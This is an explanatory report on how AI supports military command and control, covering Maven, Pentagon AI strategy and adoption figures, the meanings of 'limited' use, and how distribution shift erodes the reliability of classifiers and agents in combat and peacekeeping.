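# AI in military command and control: limited uses and reliability in combat and peacekeeping

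## Command and control, and the parts of it given to AI

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. In practice, a headquarters finds out what is happening, decides what to do, tells units to do it, and checks the results. Computer programs that support such decisions date from the 1970s. The early ones followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces this change across military uses from intelligence work to logistics.

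Command is a person's lawful authority over subordinates, held by rank or assignment, and it includes responsibility for what they do. According to *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on the subject, only an individual can command, never a headquarters, and a commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. Control means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent, which includes passing information, directing movements, taking in reports and correcting the plan. The manual treats command as more art than science and control as the reverse, because control deals in things a staff can measure, such as movement rates and supply consumption. Software handles measurable things well, so proposals for AI in headquarters tend to start with control.

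*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command from control by when each happens. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes the conditions as events unfold. These definitions do not specify who or what performs either function, which makes them useful for identifying command work that has shifted to a machine without anyone ordering the change.

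Most of this software is decision support, which informs or recommends while a person decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that such a system can describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (estimate where a column will be by nightfall), recommend (propose a plan), or do all three. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define decision support more broadly, as software that takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets them build their own displays, shares its knowledge base, and connects directly to other military systems. Their definition also includes automating steps that follow a decision, which goes somewhat beyond advice.

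### One decision, step by step

Suppose a brigade of a few thousand soldiers has orders to secure a river crossing within two days, and its headquarters begins to receive signs of an enemy column on the far bank.

The signs come as drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and typed messages from patrols. An image classifier, a model trained on labelled pictures, labels a frame of video, often with a position and a confidence score, as in "tank, 0.87". Other models do similar work on radar returns or sound. A large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language, summarises the patrols' messages. Wood and colleagues object to calling all of this "AI" because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They have a point, since a classifier can mistake a tractor for a tank but can't make up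 a patrol report, as a language model can.

Staff officers merge the reports into a common operating picture, the shared, continually updated display of where friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians are. It can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same thing. If two drones each film ten vehicles, twenty minutes apart, they may have filmed one column that moved or two separate columns, and the brigade's plan depends on which. Data-fusion software takes in reports with their times, places and descriptions, estimates which of them concern the same object, and produces one track for each object. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023) includes data fusion among the uses it maps across 18 military tasks that precede the selection and engagement of a target, eight of them in C2.

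An AI agent can take on more of this step. An agent is a model with access to tools and memory that carries out a task in several steps without an instruction at each one. In a scenario by Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains the picture for a group of warships. It identifies where the picture lacks information, queries the ships, aircraft or allied networks that seem most likely to supply it, and keeps its record when one watch of operators relieves another. The incoming officers inherit a current picture along with the agent's choice of sources. Richard and colleagues count that choice as a decision right because it determines what information the commander has to reason with.

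Next the staff draft courses of action (COAs), which are alternative plans for the mission that they offer to the commander. The brigade might rush the existing bridge at night, or build its own upstream while artillery holds the column in place. US Army doctrine, as quoted by The Lightning Press, makes this work part of a seven-step process that runs from analysing the mission to producing an order. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires each COA to differ from the others and address all the tasks. A language model takes in the higher headquarters' order, the commander's guidance and a description of the situation, and produces draft plans in prose. Three drafts that only reword the night attack would not meet the Marine Corps requirement.

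An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, published in Small Wars Journal, found AI helpful in mission analysis, the study of the task that comes before any drafting. It helped most with text-heavy work and where the staff lacked an expert. People still had to validate realism and graphics and make the final judgement. Everything later builds on mistakes made at this stage, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned, writing about staffs who do not know the process well, warns that early errors become increasingly problematic as planning goes on.

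The staff compare the plans by wargaming them. They play each one through against the enemy's likely reactions, note where it would need a variation or a follow-on operation, and refine their estimates. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an attempt at the same staff college to use language models to make this step faster and more rigorous. Other kinds of model do the calculations. A forecasting model uses planned targets, the tempo of operations and current stocks to predict, say, the ammunition each artillery unit will need over the next 72 hours. An optimiser finds the allocation of resources that best meets a goal within set constraints.

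Optimisation software might help plan air operations. Planners must match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts and tankers, often for hundreds of targets at once. When no ideal match exists, they repeat the process. The US planning cycle takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of the missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the allocation stage to the scheduling that parcel companies already do by algorithm, and propose software that would shorten the cycle. They expect access to the data to be the hard part, since much of it is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Somebody must also choose what the software optimises, because the schedule that saves the most fuel may not protect crews well.

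Some forecasts deserve more trust than others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. The time a convoy needs to reach a river depends largely on distance, road and load, so it is easier to predict than whether the enemy commander will blow up the bridge. More computing power does not remove the uncertainty about the commander's decision.

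The commander then chooses an option. Decision-support software has no authority at this step, but it may have drafted and ranked the options, and a high ranking gives a plan an advantage.

Orders turn the choice into tasks. In an article for the Modern War Institute, officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe a training rotation in Louisiana at which a tool transcribed twenty minutes of staff discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format. Software can also send orders. In the Maven Smart System, the US Department of Defense's AI-enabled command and control and targeting platform, a person's approval triggers the transfer of target data and fire orders to artillery units.

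Last, the staff check results. An image model estimates the damage from pictures taken before and after a strike, and a language model can extract similar information from the crews' mission reports. These estimates go back into the common operating picture. If the software marks the enemy column as destroyed when it has only scattered, the staff will base the next plan on that error.

### What makes a use limited

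Officials and analysts who call a use of AI "limited" may mean any of three things. The task may be narrow, as with a classifier that only finds vehicles. The software may have no authority to act, so a person must act on its output. Or a mistake may do little harm. DefenseScoop reported an example of this third kind, in which an AI tool relied on an outdated manual while US Army doctrine writers were preparing a test. An expert noticed the error, and the worst likely outcome was a bad exam question.

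A target list that a person must approve limits the software's authority but not the severity of its mistakes. The software cannot fire anything, and its task may be narrow, such as ranking buildings from which mortar fire seems to have come, but a wrong entry can lead to the death of the family inside. Blanchard and Bruun call this risk indirect because harm follows only if a person accepts the false identification and acts on it. Preventing that harm therefore depends on how well the person checks each entry, which takes time. An officer who must rule on 100 nominations in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a hurried approval even more likely.

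Rules on autonomous weapons do not necessarily cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive applies to fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not to such software. The label "low risk" can also mislead. Grand-Clément stresses that "upstream" tasks, those that come before target selection, affect the later use of force. For example, a planner could use a routine estimate of when civilians visit a market to choose the hour of a strike.

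Two common phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The American Patriot air-defence system allows either arrangement. In manual mode, the operator decides on the engagement. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the selected target by itself, and an operator who supervises it and can override it is on the loop. Auto-fire is a narrow task in which the system has full authority to act and errors have serious consequences, almost the reverse of the doctrine writers' search tool. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that settings, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine what kind of system a machine is. Neither phrase describes how much the person knows about the target or how many seconds they have.

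### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task to the required standard under stated conditions. Blanchard and Bruun's definition also includes a stated length of time. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions become harder or more unusual, for example when smoke covers the road, a sensor feed drops out or the enemy puts up decoys.

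An average score measures accuracy but not reliability. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images, 900 taken in clear weather and 100 in fog. If it gets 97 per cent of the clear images and 60 per cent of the foggy ones right, its average score is 93.3 per cent. A brigade that used it during a week of fog could expect it to be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Distribution shift is the engineering term for such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

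Average accuracy can mislead even when the weather is the same as in the test. Two classifiers could both score 90 per cent on a test with equal numbers of ten kinds of vehicle, yet make different errors. One might misidentify a random tenth of the images, whatever the vehicle, so a second photograph would usually expose the mistake. The other might identify nine kinds correctly every time but always get ambulances wrong. More photographs of an ambulance would then produce the same wrong answer, and an analyst may well take the agreement for confirmation.

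Agents add another difficulty because the output of each step becomes the input of the next. If an agent needs ten independent steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Real steps are not independent, since a later step might catch an early error or build on it. Richard and colleagues explain that variation accumulates along the chain, so identical starting inputs can lead to substantially different outputs. An agent with a lasting memory also changes from week to week without any declared update, so last month's score may apply to what was, for testing purposes, a different system.

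### Combat and peacekeeping

In combat, a headquarters faces an enemy who hides, deceives and attacks its communications, and a late decision may be useless. A peacekeeping mission normally deploys with the consent of the main parties, must treat them impartially, and may use force only in self-defence or in defence of its mandate. Its operating picture shows ceasefire violations, armed groups and threatened civilians more than targets.

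Peacekeeping troops also come from many countries. The U.S. Army manual lists what makes any multinational force hard to command: language, equipment that does not connect, limits on sharing intelligence, rules of engagement, and national caveats (restrictions a government places on the use of its own troops). All of these affect what AI can do in a mission headquarters. For example, a planning model that lacks information about national caveats could assign night patrols to a contingent whose government forbids them.

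The mix of people in view also differs, which changes how often an alert is right. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of armed people and 95 per cent of unarmed people. If half the people on camera are armed, 95 per cent of its alerts are right. In a town of 10,000 where 100 people carry weapons, it flags 95 of those 100 but also 495 of the 9,900 who are unarmed, so about five in six alerts are wrong.

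## What was forecast and what militaries have adopted

In 2019 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main AI office, chose projects where errors would do less damage. Its director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told an audience at the US Naval Academy that the office began with "low-consequence use cases" because they were narrow, which made results easier to assess. *DOD Focuses Early AI Use on 'Low Consequence' Applications*, the Pentagon's account of the talk in Conservative Daily News, lists humanitarian assistance and predictive maintenance (estimating when a part will fail) as the first areas and expressly excludes command and control.

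Every combatant command (a top-level US headquarters for a region or function) wanted help with decision support, and a typical request was to produce an operational plan in two weeks instead of two years. Shanahan agreed that the time saved would be valuable, but only if the system got the plan right, and nobody had yet shown that a system could do so. Using AI in nuclear command and missile defence was even further off. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Shanahan flatly rejected a commentator's proposal for an automatic nuclear launch system like the Soviet "Dead Hand".

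### Forecasts from 2019 to 2023

Shanahan wanted to start with low-consequence uses, but Daigle (2019), in *DoD AI chief cites progress on agency's artificial-intelligence capabilities*, quotes him as optimistic that 2020 would be a "breakout year" for fielding AI. According to FedScoop, NATO allies were also cautious and kept to maintenance and humanitarian work, and some suspected that American efforts leaned too far towards lethal weapons. They had some reason to suspect this. Only one office in the department had a policy of starting with low-consequence uses, and the Pentagon had been running Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video, since 2017.

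The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, set a firmer date in its 2021 final report. *AI and Warfare*, the chapter summary, calls for an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, meaning that service members would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commissioners expected software to automate some of the steps between a sensor and a weapon, and many uses of AI to complement people without replacing them. They also wanted mission command, under which subordinates use their own initiative within a commander's intent, to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

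Grand-Clément's 2023 map of military tasks, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, looks further ahead, to 2035, and covers what will be technically feasible, regardless of who adopts it. Grand-Clément reviewed the literature, interviewed soldiers, diplomats and engineers in September 2022, held an expert workshop that October, and checked the results in further interviews in August and September 2023. The near-future column lists capabilities that experts thought "fairly certain" or "likely" to emerge. Grand-Clément warns that a military might develop and test such a capability but never bring it into service.

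The eight command-and-control tasks on the map are:

- analysing targets;
- choosing weapons;
- assessing what those weapons will do;
- estimating collateral damage and ways to reduce it;
- developing the mission plan;
- planning for contingencies, such as lost communications;
- adapting manoeuvres during the battle;
- assessing the campaign's effects as it goes on.

The experts thought software could already offer several courses of action for a mission plan within a single domain, such as land or air. They expected that in the near future it could also produce plans that combined domains and derive new tactics from patterns in past decisions.

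ChatGPT came out between the workshop and the last interviews, and the footnotes show its effect. Some experts had come to regard automatic reports and the extraction of key points as existing capabilities, while others still placed them in the future. The footnotes move one entry, on recommending courses of action from target analysis, closer to the present. Even so, Grand-Clément expected mostly improvements to existing capabilities by 2035 and no revolution in these tasks. She also predicted that decision makers might find AI easier to accept in tasks that precede the use of force, because it is less visible there.

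### Maven becomes a permanent program

The Pentagon started Project Maven to relieve analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. It wanted models that would point them to the frames worth seeing. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Palantir took over and built a full command-and-control platform, which the company says draws on more than 150 sources. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that the department was dividing up the project and that an official blamed Congress for holding up the transfer.

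On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make the Maven Smart System a program of record. That status gives a system its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, so it no longer depends on funding for experiments. The memo put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts and moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the JAIC's successor. Officials expected Maven to become a program of record by 30 September.

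Tom's Hardware reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users in March, four times as many as two years earlier. Two months later Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a House subcommittee that it had over 50,000. The war with Iran was already under way when the first figure appeared. Stanley (2026) writes in *Written Statement for the Record* that his teams have worked overtime since February to support the campaign.

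In August 2025 the Marine Corps bought a Maven licence that covered selected commands and worked only on the military's secret-level network. A new licence, announced on 1 October 2026, lets every command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network it has permission for. According to Terrill's report on the agreement in Military Times, about 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. The Corps had also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

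NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, five years after its members told Shanahan they preferred to use AI for maintenance and disaster relief. At US European Command, Stanley's office and the command's staff adapted Maven to replace the older common operating picture. By September 2026, Stanley was listing logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses, and told a conference that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov.

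### The 2026 strategy and its two largest projects

Shanahan's exclusion of command and control had lapsed before the present administration took office. In December 2024 the Pentagon set up a unit to speed the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists command and control first among the warfighting areas. A release carried by the 315th Airlift Wing describes 15 areas, with the first pilot projects covering four of them, two in warfighting and two in administration.

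Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further in January 2026. The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Each was to have one accountable leader, monthly progress reports, and a first demonstration by a partner user within six months. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Shanahan had wanted to see the reward before accepting the risk, but the new strategy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait.

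Hegseth also ordered contract language that permits "any lawful use" of the AI the department buys. Defense One (2026) noted that he did not explicitly withdraw the long-standing preference for meaningful human control, which could cause confusion about which standard applies.

GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, moved fastest. In December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told DefenseScoop (2025) that AI tools would start to reach some or all of the department's 3 million users within days or weeks. By May 2026 it was the only pace-setting project the CDAO had rolled out, according to the Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Stanley counted 1.2 million users that month and more than 60,000 AI agents, including some that search federal law and others that give guidance on the law of armed conflict.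 Much of the work is ordinary paperwork. In Fortune (2026), Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write and takes five with AI. The department owed Congress about 1,400 such reports in 2020.

Agent Network supports commanders' decisions much more directly. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026, in partnership with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, using technology from Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to MeriTalk, the first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials want a common network of agents so that units don't have to build their own.

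The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". January's strategy memo had described the project as extending from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Both descriptions can be true if a person approves each target. Even then, the commander sees only the findings that the agents pass on. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

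The six-month deadline for the first demonstrations passed on 9 July. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the department missed it and did not say where the demonstrations stood. The launch of Agent Network two weeks earlier doesn't settle whether the department met the deadline, because announcing a tool doesn't mean a partner command has shown that it works. Money may be part of the explanation. On the day of the deadline, Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the strategy's funding fell short of its ambitions.

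### Outside the United States

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" and could make mistakes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a Ukrainian computing network of Western cloud services, domestic data centres and small machines near the front that is already under strain as the army uses more AI for targeting and coordination. The United States, NATO and the European Union also use AI-enabled platforms to support Ukraine, coordinating training and military aid in a shared environment that runs on the Pentagon's data platform.

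The public evidence on China is mostly about intentions. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET reviewed thousands of procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army and found that it was seeking AI decision-support systems, tools against US naval forces, and tools for manipulating information. The requests don't establish whether any of these were delivered or whether officers rely on them. Russian forces feed data from their drone operations in Ukraine into two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited by Tom's Hardware. This evidence isn't enough to rank countries by adoption.

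### How limited the adopted uses are

Few of the main American uses are limited in task, authority and likely harm all at once.

| Use | Narrow task? | Must a person act on the output? | Little harm from a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting helicopter faults (2019) | Yes | Yes | Usually, though a missed fault could cause a crash |
| Drafting reports to Congress with AI | No, the model is general | Yes | Yes |
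| Marine situation reports in Maven | Yes | Yes | Not always, since a wrong position misleads the staff above |
| Target recommendations in Maven | Yes for a classifier, no for the platform | Yes | No |
| Options from Agent Network | No | Yes | No |

Only the middle column still holds throughout. Shanahan chose his projects because they were limited in nearly every way. Seven years later, the Pentagon's newest tools handle broad tasks in which mistakes can kill, and they are "limited" by the requirement for a person's approval.

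Even that requirement leaves gaps earlier in the process. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no human involved in producing or distributing it. A commander would still decide how to act on such a report, but no analyst would have read it first. A commander who assumes an analyst has read it will trust it too much.

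The forecasts have a mixed record. Shanahan was right that low-consequence uses would be easier to start with, but wrong to expect a breakout in 2020. If Maven's active users had quadrupled to 20,000 in the two years to March 2026, there were only about 5,000 in March 2024, so the breakout came at least four years late. The US military narrowly missed the commission's 2025 target on access, as GenAI.mil reached a million people within months of the deadline. It fell further short on skills. Stanley reported training for just over 30,000 people on a platform with 1.2 million users, or about one in forty. The commission's expectation that AI would complement people has held so far, at least in formal authority.

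Grand-Clément's forecast has nine years left to run, but American tools already do some of what it predicted. Agents that draw on many intelligence and operational systems to recommend courses of action come close to its cross-domain planning, although the quality of their recommendations can't be judged from an announcement. Her guess about visibility also looks sound. The fiercest public quarrel over military AI in early 2026, between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while software that drafts plans attracted far less attention.

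### What accounts, contracts and announcements leave out

Stanley's figure of 50,000 Maven users appears in the same sentence as "hundreds of users" working in the system at once. Both can be correct, because an account shows only that someone can log in. The March count was of active users, but Stanley did not define his, so an unknown part of the increase from 20,000 to 50,000 may come from a change in counting. The Marine Corps figure is more informative because it covers a single month. Its 5,500 users are about 3 per cent of the roughly 170,000 active-duty Marines. The number alone doesn't show whether they are most of the intelligence and operations staff who need such a tool or a fraction of them, or how many built a strike plan in Maven rather than just opening a map.

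Contract values are an even less precise measure of adoption. The Pentagon awarded a $480 million Maven contract in May 2024 and a year later raised its ceiling, the most the government may spend, to $1.3 billion. The Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir, from July 2025, merged 75 existing contracts, so it doesn't show what Maven costs. Most of the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the 2026 defence budget is for drones and other uncrewed aircraft, while $1.2 billion is for supporting software.

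In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered metrics of AI usage and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. These rules give commanders a reason to raise their usage figures by opening accounts, and to put an AI tool into the next exercise, whether or not their staff find it helpful.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, saw this happen with an earlier technology. The Army spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones were slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units deployed to combat without them. Official statements still made the adoption look successful. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and was still publishing papers praising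 the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program.

### Will use stay narrow?

Steckler argues more broadly that institutions will slow military AI more than its promoters expect. He identifies eight kinds of obstacle: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. These can occur together or in sequence. A tool that works still needs funding and must pass its tests, and then a unit has to learn to use it and trust it. According to a defence official whom Steckler interviewed, a warship's captain put off an AI software update during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because he was unsure about using the system in combat, even though the technology was ready and paid for.

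Steckler argues that how quickly militaries overcome these obstacles depends on the kind of war. In peacetime or a limited war, officers have little reason to risk their careers on an unproven method. In a total war against an equal opponent, political and bureaucratic resistance would collapse first, and culture would change once losses mounted. Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, although its leaders had at first been dismissive of cheap piloted drones. Some technical, industrial and integration problems would persist however urgent the need. Steckler considers today's American systems mostly narrow data-processing aids and argues that faster strikes on Iran did not change how the United States fights.

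Steckler's main case is drones, and his argument is somewhat weaker for headquarters software. A planning tool needs no rare-earth magnets or catapults. Testing it costs less, as he acknowledges, and oversight of non-lethal tools is lighter. The obstacles that still apply are unreliable output, scattered and unlabelled data, shortages of computing power, and officers' trust. Unreliable output is the most likely of these to diminish without Pentagon reform, because commercial laboratories are working on it for their own reasons.

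People who expect military use of AI to widen quickly argue from that point. A better general model can replace an older one for every user of a platform at once, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of public release. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, called AI a "nonlinear tool" for making better decisions than an opponent. Competition pushes governments to adopt AI, since none wants to learn in a war that its rival's staff plans faster. AI may also reduce the bureaucratic delays that slow its own adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* suggests that software could draft contracts in hours instead of weeks, and Stanley's office is already piloting the idea.

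Ambitions have kept growing too. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for making the plan more definite (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Unlike older military software, general models come from companies with views about how they should be used, which can obstruct adoption. Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude models into Maven. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Analysts thought that removing Claude from classified networks could take up to 18 months. Adoption can therefore reverse for reasons unrelated to performance, although the Pentagon found another supplier, OpenAI, within weeks.

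The two camps disagree less about formal authority than their language suggests. For now, they dispute how much of the work before a commander approves force passes to software, and in how many headquarters. Steckler finds it hard to foresee commanders losing the power to approve force in the near future. President Trump has said that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 declares targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental" functions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the same act requires senior officials to form an AI Futures Steering Committee, so policy may change.

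The events of 2026 count somewhat against Steckler on that question. The war with Iran counts as limited by his standard, and Maven spread quickly during it. He would reply that a combatant command can adopt a platform by order, but thousands of subordinate units have to change how they train, and the user counts don't show that they have. The Marine Corps will provide an early test. If every Marine command can now open accounts and monthly use stays near 5,500, access was not the main barrier.

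## Why changing conditions make AI less reliable

A commander using Maven in a valley where nobody has used it before must decide how far to trust it. Its test scores come from other places and times. If conditions in the valley differ from those in the tests, a problem known as distribution shift, the scores can be misleading even if the software hasn't changed.

### Three ways for conditions to change

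Statisticians describe a classifier's task with two quantities. The input, x, is what the sensor records, such as a frame of video. The label, y, is the correct answer, such as "tank" or "bus". The probability of meeting a given input together with a given label splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the picture. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three types of shift from this formula by holding one factor fixed while the factor it is multiplied by changes.

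In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. For example, a model trained only on images of tanks in summer may miss a tank under snow, even though the correct label is still "tank". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. They trace such shifts to heavier fog or rain than the designers expected, faulty cameras that blur the picture, and owners who take a system somewhere it wasn't built for, such as by importing an American car to Britain. Terrain matters for the same reason. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

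In prior probability shift, the mix of cases changes while each kind of case looks the same as before. A new enemy can cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tanks and fuel trucks look alike under camouflage nets, and that 80 of every 100 netted shapes in the training images were tanks. The best guess for a netted shape is "tank", which is right 80 per cent of the time. If a new enemy has fewer tanks, and only 20 in 100 netted shapes are tanks, the same guess is right 20 per cent of the time. A staff that knows the new proportions can correct for them. A vehicle that isn't among the model's labels is harder to correct for, because a classifier with ten labels will normally still pick one of the ten.

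In concept shift, the same input takes on a different meaning. For example, militia fighters in a district may always have driven white pickup trucks, until families begin to flee in the same trucks along the same road. The correct label then changes even though the images look the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, since no learning procedure can cope with arbitrary changes in what a sign means. A sharper camera wouldn't help, and neither would an alarm for unfamiliar images, because these images are familiar. Somebody has to find out who is in the trucks, then correct the system or stop using it.

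A single move can cause all of these changes at once. When a force moves from the desert to a city, the backgrounds are new, far more of the people in view are civilians, and a man on a roof with a phone is more likely to be looking for a signal than directing mortar fire.

### One system, several scores

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a system identifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 60 per cent of the time in degraded ones, such as smoke or heavy rain. In a test where 90 per cent of the cases are clear, it scores

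0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent.

In a campaign where only 30 per cent are clear, it scores

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 per cent.

The system is the same, but its error rate has risen from 8.5 to 29.5 per cent because a much larger share of its cases are now of the kind it always handled badly.

An army that relies on an average score can also buy the wrong system. A rival product that scores 90 per cent in both clear air and smoke would score 1.5 points lower in the test but 19.5 points higher in the campaign. It would be the better choice whenever fewer than about 86 per cent of cases were clear. Buyers can work this out in advance if they have separate scores for each condition and a fair estimate of how often each will occur. But an enemy who knows about the weakness can choose to attack in smoke, where the first system scores only 60 per cent.

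Accuracy could fall below even 60 per cent under a kind of interference that no test included. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues a line of work, dating from 2006, that bounds a model's error in a new setting by its error in the old one plus a measure of how much the two settings differ. If the old error is 5 per cent and the shift adds at most 20 points, the new error cannot exceed 25 per cent. The paper also drops the usual assumption that each input has exactly one right answer, which suits the case of the pickup trucks, where the answer depends on passengers the camera can't see. However, a headquarters can seldom use such a bound on its first day in a new place, because measuring a concept shift requires correctly labelled cases from that place, which it doesn't have yet.

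A more practical safeguard is an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which tests have shown that a system works. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees lapse outside the conditions a system was designed for, and that there are gaps within those conditions too. For example, a self-driving car built for Europe isn't designed to read Chinese road signs, but it may also misread a rare European sign because its training set contained too few examples. Browne (2025) notes in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a military model can still fail on inputs unlike its training data, even after it has reached the stage of a working prototype in an operational environment.

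### What war adds

Any organisation that moves a model to a new place faces these problems. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, expects errors to become more frequent and more serious when AI moves from commercial fields into war, and finds no sign of Pentagon-wide metrics for predicting them. Kuntz nevertheless wants large networks that link sensors to weapons in order to deter China.

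The first difficulty is a shortage of data. Forecasters have vast numbers of weather measurements, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with uprisings, of which history offers hundreds of examples at most. The same shortage limits warnings of violence in peacekeeping missions. Armies also lack data on an enemy's best weapons, which are often rare and which the enemy hides most carefully. Simulated data can fill some gaps, but nobody can check a simulated population's reaction to an occupation against reality the way engineers can check a simulated missile.

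The data armies do have are skewed. A single sensor can fill the data with reports from one area, while units with poor communications report their own positions badly. Jamming makes this worse, and in Ukraine it affects satellite navigation, control channels and data links, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. The units under the heaviest attack may be unable to report, and a model that treats missing reports as a sign of calm would then show their sector as the quietest.

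The war in Ukraine is producing large amounts of combat data, but mostly from drones. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) quotes the official as expecting the advantage to go to whichever system has more data and understands it better. One company plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). Data on headquarters decisions are still lacking. A corps commander's decision to withdraw across a river, for example, might appear in the records only a handful of times. The drone footage has limits too, since the 90,000 images in an hour of video at 25 frames a second may all show the same truck, and all the footage comes from one war.

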